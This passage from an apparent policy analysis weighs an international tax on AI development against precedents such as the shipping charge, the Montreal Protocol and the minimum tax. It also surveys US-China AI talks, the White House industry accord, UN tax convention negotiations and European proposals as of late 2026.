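For now, the interests of the strongest state count against an agreement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He could treat an AI tax as he treated the shipping charge, and the United States would have more to lose because it leads the world in AI but not in shipping. But the same article also quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, calling on Congress to urgently pause the development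 of advanced AI. American policy on CFCs also had to change before the Montreal Protocol was possible, but by then the benefits to Americans were estimated at more than sixty times the cost. No estimate for AI is nearly as authoritative.

On these four points, a tax on AI development is more like the shipping charge than the Montreal Protocol, though there are far fewer companies to watch. The minimum tax may therefore be the better model, because each government could apply it to its own developers, and those that joined early would not have to wait for an international vote.

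### Where governments stood in December 2026

The United States and China had begun to talk about AI, though not about taxing it. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue and a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

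Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that both governments promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad, and China threatened countermeasures. The two presidents expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20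 summit in Miami.

An incident channel is a much smaller step than a tax, but it requires some of the same preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first need a domestic system that makes its AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to mention. This work would give both governments officials who knew the developers, and some practice in agreeing on a definition. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, is less hopeful and thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow.

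Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. A tax on research computing would also need outside auditors, but the accord is not legally binding and does not cover foreign companies.

The largest negotiation on international tax is at the United Nations, where governments have been drafting a framework convention on tax cooperation since 2025, along with two protocols, one on cross-border services and one on disputes. Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) reports that formal drafts of all three existed by September. Bajpai writes that the sixth session runs in Nairobi from 30 November to 10 December, and that three more will follow before the texts go to the General Assembly in September 2027. African countries, led by Nigeria, started the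 process because they had little influence over the older rules, which rich countries had mostly written.

Under older tax rules, a country often cannot tax a foreign company that has customers there but no office or staff, such as a company that sells AI from California to businesses in Kenya. If the services protocol lets Kenya tax those earnings, it could help build the registers and the cooperation between tax offices that a tax on AI sales would need. But the protocol is meant to divide tax revenue between countries, and a tax on income from services would do little to slow AI.

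Eight countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, voted against the terms of the negotiations for a UN tax convention. The United States left the talks in February 2025, according to Eurodad's *Momentum builds in UN Tax Convention negotiations*, and Bajpai reports that it intends to reject whatever they produce. The other governments have continued negotiating. Tove Maria Ryding of Eurodad, which campaigns for the convention, argues that American companies will have to follow the rules of any country where they want to do business. Canada's experience with its digital services tax suggests that a country's ability to enforce its rules on these companies depends on how much it sells to the United States.

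Some politicians want to tax AI in several countries at once. Pasquale Tridico, an Italian member of the European Parliament, called in 2024 for a tax across Europe, but Bloomberg Government reports that he was unsure how to design it. The European Parliament cannot impose a tax itself, and the EU's member states would have to agree to one unanimously.
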